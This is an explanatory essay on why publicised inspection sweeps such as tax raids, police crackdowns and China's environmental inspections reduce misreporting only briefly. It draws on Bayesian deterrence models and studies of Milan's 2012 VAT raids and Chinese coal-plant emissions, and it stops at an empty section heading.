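# Publicised inspection sweeps: why they reduce deception briefly and how the effect fades

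## What a publicised sweep is and how its effect is measured

A publicised inspection sweep is a set of checks that an authority concentrates in a short time or a small area and makes sure people hear about. For example, tax officers visit every bar in a resort over one weekend, or an environment ministry sends teams into a province for a month. Police run similar sweeps on roads and street corners, usually called "crackdowns" or "blitzes". The authority hopes to deter everyone who hears of the sweep, including people it doesn't inspect, from misreporting, which means giving an authority a false account, for example by leaving sales off the books or hiding banned goods. Violations often fall, but they tend to rise again within days or months, sometimes while the inspectors are still at work.

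Continuous monitoring is the opposite of a sweep. It covers every report, or every day, at a constant rate. Wage records that employers send to the tax office for each worker make this possible, as does a speed camera that never switches off. A sweep need not involve more inspections than a steady routine. An authority that can make 52 visits a year to one market can make one a week or make them all in the first fortnight of January. The average rate over the year is the same either way, but the traders' beliefs on 1 February about the risk of inspection probably differ.

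Much of the vocabulary comes from research on policing, which deals with offences such as robbery and drug dealing rather than false reports. Scott (2003), in *The Benefits and Consequences of Police Crackdowns*, a guide for American police departments, defines crackdowns as "sudden and dramatic increases in police officer presence, sanctions, and threats of apprehension". Police officers often use "sweep" more narrowly, for a coordinated operation to find and arrest large numbers of offenders. A tax or market sweep may involve no arrests, but the same reasoning about risk applies.

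### What a sweep changes

A sweep most obviously changes the true inspection rate, the share of days, firms or tax returns that inspectors check. But behaviour depends on the perceived risk, which is the potential cheat's own estimate of the probability of an inspection. A sweep also changes salience, meaning how strongly inspection holds people's attention, apart from anything they learn about the rate. A trader may know that inspectors come one day in ten and still give it little thought until a government van parks outside.

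Perceived risk and the true rate can change separately. Scott describes a campaign against a crack market on University Avenue in San Diego in which officers casually leaked word of coming drug sweeps, only some of which took place. The rumours could raise the perceived risk on days when the true rate had not changed. This account comes from the police department's own entry for an award, so it is better evidence of the technique than of its success. The true rate can also fall while the official sweep continues, because police often carry out a crackdown less rigorously as it goes on, as Scott notes. Part of any return to offending is then a response to a real drop in risk.

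Salience is the hardest of these to isolate, because whatever draws attention to inspectors usually also gives people new information about them. Dur and Vollaard (2019) came close in *Salience of law enforcement*. They worked with officers who already looked for illegally dumped household rubbish in a mid-sized city. At a random subset of 56 locations, the officers continued their regular enforcement but also put a brightly coloured label on the bags they found, stating that law enforcement had found the bag and that the fine was at least 90 euros. An earlier version of the paper (Dur and Vollaard, 2017) reported a substantial reduction in dumping at containers for general rubbish and none at containers for glass and paper. The overall estimate was negative but imprecise. The labels did not fully isolate salience, because they could also change the perceived risk for residents who had thought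 that nobody checked the bags.

### The deterrence threshold

Suppose a shopkeeper can gain 100 by leaving a day's sales off the books, and an inspector who comes that day will fine her 500. If she thinks the probability of a visit is *p*, her expected profit from cheating is 100 − 500*p*. She therefore expects to gain from cheating only if *p* is below 100/500, or 20%. This level of perceived risk is her deterrence threshold. If the inspector also took back the 100, the threshold would drop to 100/600, about 17%.

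The reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 described offenders as weighing the rewards of an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. Loughran, Brame and colleagues (2015) set out a similar scheme in *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*. The scheme leaves out a good deal, including honesty and any dislike of risk, but it can include shame. Nagin (1998), in *Criminal Deterrence Research at the Outset of the Twenty-First Century*, interprets survey evidence as showing that official sanctions deter mainly through the stigma they bring. Stigma enters the calculation as a larger fine would. If public exposure would cost the shopkeeper another 500, her threshold falls to 10%.

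Because of the threshold, a sweep changes the shopkeeper's behaviour only if it raises her estimate of the inspection rate past that point. Raising her estimate from 5% to 15% has no effect, since she cheats at both, but raising it from 15% to 25% stops her altogether. The true inspection rate affects her decision only through her estimate of it.

### Learning an unknown inspection rate

The shopkeeper does not know the true inspection rate, so she has to infer it from which days inspectors visit. The standard account of how to do this is Bayesian updating, in which she starts with a prior belief and revises it by as much as the new evidence warrants. A convenient form for the belief is the Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the possible rates between 0 and 1. Beta(*a*, *b*) is roughly the belief of someone who has seen *a* days with a visit and *b* days without, and its mean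 is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Suppose she starts at Beta(1, 9). Her estimate is 1/10, or 10%, well below the threshold, so she cheats. Then a sweep reaches her street, and inspectors come three days in a row. Each visit adds one to the first count, which brings her to Beta(4, 9), with a mean of 4/13, or about 31%, and she stops cheating. After the inspectors leave, each day without an inspection adds one to the second count, so after *n* such days her estimate is 4/(13 + *n*).

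| Quiet days since the last visit | Her estimate of the daily risk | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/13 = 31% | No |
| 3 | 4/16 = 25% | No |
| 7 | 4/20 = 20% | Break-even |
| 8 | 4/21 = 19% | Yes |
| 27 | 4/40 = 10% | Yes |

So she refrains from cheating for a week and then resumes. She still remembers the three visits and gives them as much weight as before, so the effect can fade this way without forgetting or error. The figure of 27 days follows from her starting belief that the rate of visits was 10%, because three visits in thirty days is the same rate.

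The strength of her prior makes a large difference. A trader with long experience might start at Beta(10, 90), which has the same mean of 10% but ten times the weight behind it. Three visits raise his estimate only to 13/103, under 13%, and he never stops cheating. Some evidence suggests that real offenders differ in this way. Anwar and Loughran (2011), in *Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders*, estimated that an arrest raises a young offender's perceived probability of getting caught by 6.3 percent compared with committing the same crime and getting away with it, and that experienced offenders respond less than novices. Nagin reports that earlier tests of Bayesian learning among offenders gave mixed results, though in one survey of more than 1,000 convicted felons, those whom police had arrested more often per crime also thought arrest more likely,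 which fits the theory.

Traders also differ in how much they gain by cheating. With the same beliefs and the same fine, a trader who stands to make 150 has a threshold of 30% and cheats again after one quiet day, while one who stands to make 60 stays honest for three weeks. Each trader switches overnight, but they switch on different days, so the total amount of cheating on the street rises gradually. A smooth decay curve in aggregate data therefore doesn't show that any individual trader's behaviour changed gradually.

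All this assumes that the shopkeeper treats the inspection rate as one fixed number. If she knows that the visits belonged to a sweep that has ended, she will treat them as evidence only about sweep days. On the morning after the announced end, her estimate returns to 10% and she resumes cheating at once. Another trader may know about sweeps but not have heard whether this one is over. Suppose he expects a visit on 90% of sweep days and 10% of ordinary days, and is 90% sure that the sweep is still on. His confidence falls to 50% after one day without a visit and to 10% after two, which leaves him with a perceived risk of 18%, and he cheats again on the third day. The same three visits can therefore deter cheating for a week, for two days or not at all after the sweep, depending on what traders know about the timetable. Announcing the start of a sweep helps the authority, but announcing its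 end helps traders who want to cheat.

A rival explanation does not require the estimate to change. People tend to dislike gambles whose odds they do not know, which decision theorists call ambiguity aversion. Most prefer a 50% chance of $10 to a lottery in which somebody first draws the chance of winning at random from between 0 and 1, although the overall odds are identical. Nagin points out that a crackdown could deter merely by making the risk harder to judge, and that the effect would then fade as offenders learned what the new risk was. The standard deviation of the shopkeeper's belief about the rate is 9 percentage points before the sweep, 12 after the third visit and under 5 by the twenty-seventh quiet day. Her uncertainty therefore rises and falls along with her estimate, so an observer could not tell from her behaviour which of the two was deterring her.

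If ambiguity deters people, an authority could keep them honest by constantly changing its methods, but if offenders simply overestimate the risk at first, Nagin thinks they are less likely to be fooled repeatedly. In 1998 he saw no basis for choosing between the two explanations. Both also take the authority's behaviour as given, whereas in an inspection game the inspector and the inspected each choose based on what they expect the other to do.

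### Sherman's review of police crackdowns

The standard terms for what happens next come from a 1990 review by the criminologist Lawrence Sherman. The initial fall is the drop in violations during the sweep. Decay is the return of violations towards their old level, which can begin during or after the sweep. Sherman called the early kind "initial deterrence decay" and attributed it to offenders learning by trial and error that they had overestimated the chance of getting caught. Residual deterrence, such as the shopkeeper's week of honesty in the example above, is the part of the fall that remains after the inspectors leave, until people learn from experience or word of mouth that offending is safe again.

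Rebound is a rise in violations above the old level after the sweep has ended. It can occur in the Beta example if the authority makes up for the sweep's extra inspections by carrying out none afterwards. A trader with only 40 to gain has a threshold of 8%, so he was honest before the sweep, when he put the risk at 10%. After 38 days without an inspection, his estimate falls to 4/51, just under 8%, and he starts to cheat.

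Sherman collected 18 case studies of police crackdowns, 15 of which showed an initial fall. In most of the long crackdowns with an initial fall, the effect began to fade after a short period, in some cases even though police maintained their presence or increased the sanctions. Five of the studies showed residual deterrence, meaning that the effect continued after the crackdown ended, and in two of these it lasted longer than the crackdown had. Only studies that kept collecting data after the police left could show residual deterrence, so five out of 18 is not a success rate. Encouraged by these five, Sherman suggested that police should keep crackdowns short and rotate them among targets.

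The underlying studies were mostly weak. They usually compared crime in one place before and after a crackdown. In *Attacking Crime*, Sherman (1992) wrote that each such quasi-experiment "is still essentially an anecdote", though he thought that many similar cases together gave a basis for beginning to generalise. His model for treating them was a well-known analysis of a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut in the 1950s. Traffic accidents fell after the crackdown began, but a change in the weather or in how officials recorded accidents could have explained the fall. The most awkward alternative explanation is regression to the mean. Governments tend to launch crackdowns after an unusually bad spell, which tends to give way to a more ordinary one whatever the police do. The remedy was to compare Connecticut with neighbouring states that had the same weather but no crackdown.

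Regression to the mean can produce an initial fall. It is less likely to produce the later fading, because a figure that has returned to its average has no particular reason to rise again. The fading in Sherman's cases is therefore perhaps a little more believable than the size of the falls. But Scott observes that researchers mostly study crackdowns that police have planned and focused well, so the published cases probably make ordinary crackdowns look more effective than they are.

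### The Philadelphia foot patrols

A much stronger test came in 2009, when the Philadelphia police sent 240 newly trained officers to patrol 60 small, violent areas on foot. Researchers had picked the 60 at random from blocks of comparable areas, and another 60 served as controls, with only the usual car patrols. The officers walked in pairs, in two shifts from 10 a.m. to 2 a.m., five days a week. Because they graduated from the academy in two batches, some areas had foot patrols for 22 weeks and others for 12. In their original evaluation, *The Philadelphia Foot Patrol Experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taniguchi and colleagues (2011) found that the patrols reduced violent crime, but only in areas that had enough of it to begin with.

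Sorg, Haberman and colleagues (2013), in *Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots*, reanalysed the data using Sherman's terms, counting violent crimes in each beat every two weeks. Over the patrol period, violent crime averaged about 16% below the controls in the 22-week beats and 20% below in the 12-week beats. In the 22-week beats, the gap shrank from about 22% in the first two weeks to 2% in the last two. They found no significant decay in the 12-week beats. They also found no residual deterrence, as neither group differed significantly from its controls in the three months after the patrols ended. Some commanders had kept a few officers on foot after the official end, which should have made a lasting effect easier to find.

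The figures for decay deserve some caution because Sorg and colleagues assumed that the effect declined in a straight line. They represented decay by a variable that starts at 11 in the first fortnight and steps down to 1 in the last, and estimated a single coefficient of about 2% per step. This gives an effect of about 22% in the first fortnight and 2% in the last. A patrol effect that held steady for all 22 weeks would also have pushed the coefficient away from zero, so the result fits decay well but does not exclude a constant effect. For the 12-week beats, in areas that had less violence to start with, the estimated slope was steeper, about 4.5% per fortnight, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This does not establish that a three-month sweep is short enough to escape decay, and Sorg and colleagues thought it premature to prescribe a length.

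Some of the crime had moved. During the patrols, the target areas had 90 fewer violent crimes relative to the controls, while the surrounding streets had 37 more, a net reduction of 53. In the three months after the patrols ended, violence fell by nearly 15% in the surrounding streets and about 5% in the controls, but stayed roughly flat in the target areas. Sorg and colleagues suspect that offenders were returning to the target areas, though they call this speculative because nobody tracked the offenders.

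### What it takes to measure decay

A study needs a comparison group to measure how the effect fades, as well as the initial fall. Violent crime varies by season, and the Philadelphia patrols ran from spring into autumn, so without the control beats, researchers could have mistaken a summer rise in crime for fading deterrence. Publicity makes a good comparison group harder to find. If traders in the next town read about the sweep and become more careful, they no longer show what would have happened without it, and the measured effect is too small. A study should also report the change in traders who only heard about the sweep. This indirect effect is often a larger part of what the authority wanted than the direct effect on the traders whom inspectors visited.

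The data also have to be frequent. The shopkeeper's relapse took eight days. If every trader in a town stopped cheating for ten days and then resumed, quarterly figures would show violations down by 11% but not how they changed within the quarter, and an annual tax return would show almost no change. Philadelphia's fortnightly counts were frequent enough for a sweep of several months, but would not be for a weekend sweep.

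The number of violations found is a poor measure of a sweep's effect because it usually rises when more inspectors are looking. In the Philadelphia beats, pedestrian stops went up by 64% and arrests by 13% while violent crime fell. Declared sales or emissions have a different weakness, which is that the firm that may be cheating reports them. It can report honestly on the item inspectors are checking and misreport another instead. A study needs a record that the firm cannot falsify and that does not change just because there are more inspections.

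Speed cameras come close to this ideal. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, used records from a camera system in Ricany, a commuter town outside Prague. The system logged the speed of every passing car, whether or not it broke the limit, and the records covered more than a million cars over several years. Cars going more than 14 km/h over the limit triggered a ticket automatically, so the researchers could estimate a ticket's effect by comparing drivers just above that cutoff with drivers just below it. A ticket cut the share of a car's trips above the speed limit by a third, from 30% to 20%, and the chance of a further ticket by 70%. The effect was immediate and showed no sign of fading after two years.

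Dušek and Traxler conclude that the drivers had learned something about enforcement, since a brief rise in attention should have worn off. Unlike the shopkeeper's inspections, the cameras stayed on, so the drivers' new, higher estimate of the risk stayed accurate. They also had little chance to revise it downwards, because a driver who has slowed down learns nothing about how often speeding goes unpunished. A shopkeeper, by contrast, can see that no inspector has come today whether she cheated or not.

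## The televised tax raids in Milan, January 2012

In January 2012 the Italian authorities raided bars and shops in both Milan and Genoa, but only the Milan raid became big news. Genoa therefore provided a largely unplanned comparison group, which tax sweeps rarely have. Economists later compared the value-added tax (VAT) that traders paid in the two cities to estimate what publicity adds to a raid.

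The publicised raids had begun a month earlier in Cortina d'Ampezzo, an expensive ski resort in the Dolomites. Mario Monti's government had taken office in November 2011, during a debt crisis, and had just raised taxes and cut spending. On 30 December, 80 inspectors from the revenue agency (Agenzia delle Entrate) went through the resort's hotels, restaurants and jewellers. Restaurants recorded more than double the previous day's takings while inspectors watched their tills, according to Financial Mirror's *Tax inspectors hit jackpot in Italian ski resort*. Of the 251 luxury cars the inspectors checked, 42 belonged to people who declared incomes of less than €30,000 a year.

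The Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano reported that Attilio Befera, the head of the revenue agency, then said the raids would pause for January, the low season, and resume in other resorts. Milan's bar owners so had some reason to feel safe on the evening of Saturday 28 January. Inspectors arrived before opening time, sat by the tills for about seven hours and left when the venues closed at around two in the morning, according to Blitz Quotidiano. The newspaper l'Unità (2012) reported 405 inspectors for 115 bars, restaurants and clubs, while more than 100 municipal police officers stopped luxury cars outside. On Sunday the finance police, the Guardia di Finanza, checked shops in the centre. The checks covered about 350 businesses over the two days, and the revenue agency let television stations broadcast them live.

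The venues' takings on the Saturday night of the raids were on average 44% higher than a week earlier, and the agency announced that 48% of the businesses it had checked were breaking the rules. If the two Saturdays were equally busy, a 44% rise means that the venues normally left about 31% of their sales off the books (1 − 1/1.44). But with an inspector sitting beside the till, the perceived risk of being caught is close to 100%, so the rise measures how much the venues had been hiding and is weak evidence about deterrence.

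### Comparing Milan with Genoa

Battiston, Duncan and colleagues (2016), in *The Italian Blitz*, looked instead for an effect on people who had only heard about the raid. They compared Milan with Genoa, where the finance police had checked about 150 businesses on 6 January in a similar raid that received much less publicity. A Google News search found 326 articles about the Milan raid and 40 about the one in Genoa. The gap arose mainly because the revenue agency deliberately publicised the Milan raid by inviting cameras, and the officials in charge gave interviews during the operation, while nobody made a similar effort in Genoa.

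The revenue agency gave the researchers data on monthly VAT payments from January 2009 to November 2013 for 18 kinds of business that sell to consumers, including bakeries, hotels, barbers and plumbers. By the 16th of each month, a business must pay the VAT it collected on the previous month's sales minus the VAT it paid on purchases. Payments in February 2012 therefore relate to sales in January, the month of the raid.

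The analysis has four steps.

1. For each sector, city and month, divide total payments by the number of businesses paying, and adjust for local prices.
2. Take the logarithm of the Milan figure and subtract the logarithm of the Genoa figure. Anything that moves both cities by the same proportion, such as a national change in the VAT rate, cancels out.
3. For each sector separately, remove the average for each year and each calendar month. This takes out slow drift between the two economies and seasonal differences. What remains is the residual, the part of the gap between the cities that the calendar does not explain.
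4. Put the residuals from all the sectors and months in order of size, and test whether the 18 from February 2012 rank higher than the rest.

The last step is a Mann-Whitney test. It uses only the rank order of the residuals, so one sector with an extreme month can't dominate the result. It also doesn't require the residuals to be normally distributed, and in most of these sectors they aren't.

Both cities had a raid, so comparing them should isolate the effect of the publicity, provided the raids were otherwise alike. In the journal version, *Audit Publicity and Tax Compliance*, Battiston, Duncan and colleagues (2018) argue that they were, because the number of checks in each city equalled about 4% of the businesses filing VAT returns in the 18 sectors. But the Genoa raid was much lighter than that figure suggests. Blitz Quotidiano reported that 30 officers made the 150 checks, which were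 spread along the coast through Portofino, Rapallo and other towns. That is an average of five checks per officer, whereas Milan had more than three inspectors per venue on the Saturday night. Some of the difference between the cities may therefore come from word of mouth about Milan's much heavier raid, which would have spread without television.

### What happened to VAT payments

The February 2012 residuals ranked higher than the rest, which would happen about 1.5% of the time if February had been an ordinary month (p = 0.015). They averaged 0.271, so VAT payments in Milan were 31% higher relative to Genoa than expected for that month, or about €4,060 more per business. The extra payments in Milan total €7.7 million if every sector responded in the same proportion, or €6.2 million if each sector's response is estimated separately. The second figure is lower because the sectors that paid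 the most VAT per business responded less.

| Payments due | Sales month | Time since the raid | Estimated extra VAT | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February | January | Nearly 3 weeks | €6.2–7.7 million | 0.015 |
| 16 March | February | 7 weeks | €3.6 million | 0.081 |
| 16 April | March | 11 weeks | None detectable | 0.784 |

The effect was probably mostly indirect. When Battiston and colleagues left out the four sectors that inspectors had raided (restaurants, bars, discotheques and clothes shops), the result for the other 14 was still significant (p = 0.030). Businesses in sectors that were not raided, such as bakeries and pharmacies, seem to have paid more tax too. The result became stronger when they left out plumbers and painters (p = 0.008), who work in customers' homes and have less reason to fear an inspection.

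These results cover the larger businesses. Firms below a turnover limit may pay VAT quarterly, and the researchers excluded those payments because they were too infrequent to show a short-lived effect. In the 18 sectors, Milan had about 2,000 monthly payers and more than twice as many quarterly ones. The results therefore leave out most of the smallest shops, where the owner works the till and can most easily skip a receipt. Their response, which nobody has measured, could have been larger.

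### Could three days of receipts produce a 31% rise?

The raid began on the evening of 28 January, so a trader who saw it on the news had three full days left to record more January sales. For example, a shop that normally declares monthly sales of 100,000 and purchases of 60,000 pays VAT on the difference of 40,000. To pay 31% more VAT, it would have to declare another 12,400 of sales. It normally declares about 9,700 of sales over three days, so it would have to more than double that amount.

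Declared sales rose by only 44% at the bars with inspectors at their tills. Suppose, generously, that every trader in Milan had been hiding as much as those bars, and became as honest as they were under observation for the last four days of the month. The shop would then declare another 5,700 and pay 14% more VAT. For a business with thinner margins, with purchases of 80,000, the same extra sales would raise the payment by 28%. But wages don't count as purchases for VAT, so barbers, laundries and beauty salons pay tax on most of what they take in, and their payments would rise by well under 14%.

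The March payments are stronger evidence for the same conclusion. They cover all 29 days of February, when traders already knew about the raid. If new receipts explained the effect, they would have brought in €7.7 million over four days in January, or about €1.9 million a day, and €3.6 million over February, or about €0.12 million a day. Deterrence would have had to fall by more than nine-tenths almost at once. This is possible, but it seems more likely that most of the rise in February payments came from something other than receipts in the last days of January.

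The most likely alternative is that traders changed what they reported when they filled in the form, which they could do until 16 February. A business could include recorded sales that it had planned to omit, or stop claiming purchases that it had never made. Battiston and colleagues mention inflated costs as a possible channel but do not try to separate it from sales. They also think that retailers evade VAT mostly by not issuing receipts. A trader can't easily undo this two weeks later, because a return showing more sales than the till had recorded would invite questions. The explanation therefore requires that traders often falsified their returns as well as failing to issue receipts.

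Milan's traders may also have become more careful earlier in the month. The Cortina raid was widely reported in the first week of January, and Milan was an obvious place for the inspectors to go next. In the example above, the shop would need only 12% more declared sales if it had the whole month to record them. The rise would then be partly a response to the publicity about Cortina, which Genoa's traders may have followed less closely. Some businesses may simply have paid on time a bill they would otherwise have paid late. This should have reduced payments in March, but they were still above normal.

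If traders mainly changed their returns, the three payment dates show how they judged the risk nearly three, seven and eleven weeks after the raid. A trader filling in a form in February could easily remember the broadcast. The data cannot show whether the broadcast made him think the risk was higher or made the risk more salient to him.

### How much one month can prove

The main weakness is that there is only one treated month and one pair of cities. The test treats the 18 sectors as separate pieces of evidence. Battiston and colleagues support this by showing that the residuals of different sectors are on average uncorrelated. But an average over five years can be close to zero even if a single event affected a whole city. A trade fair in Milan or a transport strike in Genoa in January 2012 would have affected many sectors at once.

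They also ran a more informative check, repeating the test as if the raid had happened in each of the other months. Two of those months gave lower p-values than the real one. The real month therefore ranks third out of roughly 59, and a randomly chosen month would have about a 5% chance of ranking that high. This seems a fairer summary of the evidence than 1.5%. However, both of the other months stand out because payments in Genoa were exceptionally low, whereas in February 2012 payments in Milan were exceptionally high, as one would expect if the raid had worked. When they repeated the test as if the raid had happened in January of other years, they found no effect.

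Another check replaced Genoa with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other provinces that a program selects to match the province of Milan before the raid. The program put almost all the weight on either Brescia or Monza e Brianza, depending on the data it was given, and the February effect was significant both times (p = 0.011 and 0.009). An odd month in Genoa therefore probably does not explain the result, though an odd month in Milan still could. These comparisons also cannot separate the effect of the raid from that of its publicity, because the other provinces had no raid in the study's data.

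Spillovers could bias the estimate in either direction. If the news from Milan also frightened traders in Genoa, the true effect was larger than 31%. If traders in Genoa relaxed after their own raid because they thought inspectors would not be back soon (the bomb-crater effect), the ratio would have risen without any change in Milan.

### Did traders go back to their old ways?

In the table, the estimated effect halves after a month and disappears after two. The halving is uncertain because the March estimate is only weakly distinguishable from zero, and the disappearance is harder to interpret because the method would miss a lasting effect.

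The test can detect only months that stand out from the rest of their year, because its third step removes the average for each year. Suppose the raid had permanently raised Milan's payments by 10%. Payments from February to December 2012 would all be 10% higher relative to Genoa, so the 2012 average would include almost the whole increase. Subtracting that average would leave a rise of less than 1% in the April residual. Battiston and colleagues write that their data cannot settle the long-term effect, and that they would not have trusted a lasting difference anyway, because the two cities' economies could have diverged for other reasons.

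The same arithmetic makes the February estimate too low. A jump in one month raises the average for its year by a twelfth of the jump and the average for its calendar month by about a fifth, so the residual leaves out about a quarter of the jump. The actual rise may have been closer to 45%, which would be even harder to explain with three days of receipts.

Later raids also complicated the comparison. Blitz Quotidiano (2012) reported that the finance police returned to Genoa on 23 March, made 165 checks and found irregularities in 70% of them. The police then continued through the rest of the province.

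Blitz Quotidiano reported that the two operations involved 391 checks in total. Anything that made Genoa's traders more honest in late March would lower the ratio of Milan's April payments to Genoa's, and could hide any effect that remained in Milan.

Milan had a second night raid too, about two months after the first. Blitz Quotidiano reported that takings in the inspected clubs were 50 to 100% higher than on the previous Saturday. This is perhaps the best evidence that under-reporting had returned, at least in nightlife, because a club that had declared its full takings since January would have shown little increase during an inspection. The figures cover only a handful of venues, possibly not the same ones as in January, and inspectors may have picked them because they looked suspicious. Still, the increase suggests that the most obvious targets were hiding about as much as before.

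### Why the publicised raids stopped

Battiston and colleagues estimate that the Milan raid cost at most €1.3 million, assuming that 1,200 officers each worked all 20 hours at €55 an hour. Their lower estimate of the extra VAT is almost five times that, before counting any income tax on the newly declared sales. The tax agency had recovered about €2 million from the Cortina raid by 2014, of which only €224,000 was VAT, according to the news agency ANSA (2014). If the Milan estimate is right, that raid brought in far more by frightening people who weren't inspected than the Cortina raid did by collecting from those who were caught.

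But the calculation leaves out the political backlash that the publicity also caused. After Cortina, Fabrizio Cicchitto, who led Silvio Berlusconi's party in the lower house, accused the agency of criminalising an entire town for ideological and media purposes. Blitz Quotidiano reported that Daniela Santanchè, a former junior minister, called for Befera's resignation and predicted that everyone would go to St Moritz instead. A Cortina hotel manager complained that the inspectors had treated local people like criminals. Reactions in Milan were more mixed. The mayor, Giuliano Pisapia, said that honest shopkeepers should be pleased, while the president of the region, Roberto Formigoni, wanted the campaign to cover all of Italy, not only the north.

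Befera defended the raids, telling parliament that their main purpose was deterrence. Two days after the Milan raid, he said the deterrent effect was beginning to work, though the January VAT payments were not due for another two weeks. According to Blitz Quotidiano, he denied that his agency was seeking attention and blamed the newspapers for the publicity. His denial is hard to reconcile with the live broadcasts.

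Battiston and colleagues suggest that the agency gave up publicised raids because of the controversy over the spectacle and the end of Monti's government, and note that there was talk afterwards of building "mutual trust" with taxpayers. They describe the Cortina and Milan raids as the only two of their kind. The press did cover some later raids, including the second one in Milan, so the change was less abrupt than this description implies, but none seems to have had the same build-up. The fading of the effect was apparently not a reason for ending the publicised raids, since the first estimate of the effect was published only in 2016.

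Novelty may also have contributed to the Milan raid's success, as the researchers acknowledge. Weekly broadcasts might have strengthened the habit of paying tax, or viewers might have stopped watching. Publicising that 48% of businesses break the rules is also risky, because honest traders may conclude that few others comply.

In April 2014 a new prime minister, Matteo Renzi, rejected the approach, saying that the large sums would come from cross-checking bank data rather than from surprise raids on resorts (ANSA, 2014). His government also planned to compare tax records with household electricity, gas and water bills, which inspectors could do all year without visiting anyone.

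## China's month-long environmental inspections

Since 2016 China's central government has sent teams of environmental inspectors to each province for about a month at a time. Automated stations in Chinese cities record air pollution every hour, and researchers have used their readings to trace pollution before, during and after the inspections. Hourly readings can show how quickly the effect of a sweep wears off, which monthly VAT payments are too infrequent to show.

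### How the inspections work

The central government sets environmental standards, but local governments enforce them. A city's environmental protection bureau gets its budget from the city government, which wants local factories to keep producing and paying taxes. The central teams therefore inspect local officials as well as firms. A pilot team went to Hebei, the province around Beijing, at the start of 2016, and four larger batches of inspections covered the other 30 provinces by September 2017.

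Each team made unannounced visits to firms and opened a hotline and a mailbox for complaints. It passed the complaints to the city's bureau and monitored how the bureau handled them. *Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2019) reports that inspectors investigated more than 135,000 complaints in the first round and punished over 29,000 companies. Fines totalled 1.4 billion yuan ($224 million) and averaged less than $8,000 per company, a small sum for a power station. The personal risk was more serious, as the authorities detained 1,527 people and held almost 18,000 officials accountable.

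Everyone knew that the team would leave after four or five weeks, but not whether it would come back, because the government announced further rounds only in December 2017, when the first had finished. Pollution around China's power plants came back more slowly than the cheating in the earlier example, where a shopkeeper who knows that a sweep has ended resumes cheating the next morning.

### Sulphur dioxide around coal plants

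Karplus and Wu studied 973 coal power plants in 89 cities between May 2014 and May 2018. Very few plants had usable records from chimney meters when the inspections began, so the researchers used sulphur dioxide readings from the public air-quality station nearest each plant. Sulphur dioxide is a reasonable sign of a coal plant's emissions because it does not stay in the air for long and little of it comes from traffic. In Henan province, where the researchers could check the stations against chimney meters, the two agreed closely. But the cities in the study had about eleven plants each, and Chinese cities average about five stations, so many plants must have shared a station with one another and with nearby factories, which makes the readings a less precise measure of any one plant's emissions.

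Karplus and Wu used difference-in-differences, which here compares the change in pollution around plants in inspected cities with the change over the same weeks around plants elsewhere. The order of provincial inspections does not seem to have depended on how polluted the provinces were, which avoids the regression to the mean that weakens many studies of police crackdowns. The two groups of plants differed in other ways, so the researchers gave more weight to comparison plants that resembled the inspected ones in ownership, age, earlier pollution and several other respects.

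While the inspectors were in the province, sulphur dioxide was 22 to 24% lower (25 to 27 log points). Karplus and Wu wrote in 2019 that pollution returned to its old level within about two months, which is roughly when average pollution in inspected cities across the country again matched the average in other cities. But they estimated from regressions that pollution around the power plants did not fully return until 24 to 36 weeks after the inspectors left.

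The final version of the study, published in 2023, has larger estimates. Concentrations were 25 to 52% lower during inspections than in cities that inspectors had not yet reached, and reverted by 54 to 62% on average afterwards. The new comparison group probably explains much of the increase in the first figure. In 2019 the comparison plants included some in already inspected cities, which cut their pollution again while teams inspected other places, apparently because they had heard about the new inspections. This made the measured effect too small, and Karplus and Wu had already called their 2019 estimate a lower bound.

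The figure of 54 to 62% is probably the share of the fall in pollution that was later reversed. If it is an average over all the weeks after the inspectors left, it includes the early weeks, when plants were still fairly clean, so pollution could still have returned fully to its earlier level by the end. Wu's doctoral thesis from the same year, *Local official and polluter accountability in China's environmental inspections*, reports an initial fall of 35 to 39% and a gradual return to earlier levels.

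### Switching the scrubbers on and off

A power plant can't change its equipment much in a month. But about 80% of these plants already had a scrubber, a device that removes nearly all the sulphur dioxide from the exhaust when it works properly. Karplus and Wu (2020), in a revised version of *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, cite an estimate that running one costs about a quarter of a generator's profit margin. The obvious way to pass an inspection was to run the scrubber properly while the inspectors were there.

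Plants could also have cut sulphur dioxide by burning less coal. To test for this, the researchers looked at nitrogen oxides, which rise and fall with a plant's output, and excluded plants that had equipment to remove them. Nitrogen oxides fell by only 3 to 7% during the inspections, so most of the drop in sulphur dioxide must have come from scrubbers or something else that did not reduce output.

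After the inspections, nitrogen oxides rose to between 3% and 6% above their old level and stayed there for nearly six months. Karplus and Wu suggest that plants were catching up on their annual production schedules. That probably explains only part of the rise, because a 7% cut for one month loses 7% of a month's output, while an extra 3% for nearly six months adds more than twice that. These output estimates are rough, since some of the nitrogen oxides came from vehicles.

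### Why higher-ranking plants relapsed sooner

All types of plant cut pollution by similar amounts while the inspectors were there. In the first eleven weeks afterwards, pollution rose faster around plants owned by the national or a provincial government than around those owned by a city or lower-level government. The difference later disappeared.

The likely reason is that the central team left enforcement to the city's bureau, and the city government ranks below the owners of these plants, so their managers could be fairly sure that nobody would punish them after the team left. Managers of city-owned plants had to find out whether the city had become stricter, and perhaps took a few months to conclude that it hadn't. The final version of the study also suggests that local state-owned plants may have reduced output after the inspections, which would have kept their pollution down for longer.

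This would explain why the relapse was gradual even though the departure date was known. When the sweep ended, managers knew that the central inspectors had gone, but not how the local ones would behave. Plant size is a rival explanation, because the higher-ranking plants tend to be larger. Karplus and Wu found that plants with scrubbers relapsed in every size class, though more strongly among large plants, and concluded that size alone could not explain the difference.

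The central government could have seen this happening, because it received the stations' readings automatically. Karplus and Wu offer three possible reasons why it held temporary inspections. It may have wanted to enforce the rules without permanently overriding local governments. It may have wanted information about pollution and public discontent. Or it may have wanted to show effort and direct blame at local officials. The complaints were a poor guide to which power plants were dirtiest, since residents were no more likely to complain about the worst ones. The government could still have learned from them what annoyed people, which according to Wu ranged from barbecue stalls to aluminium smelters.

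### Studies that find lasting improvement

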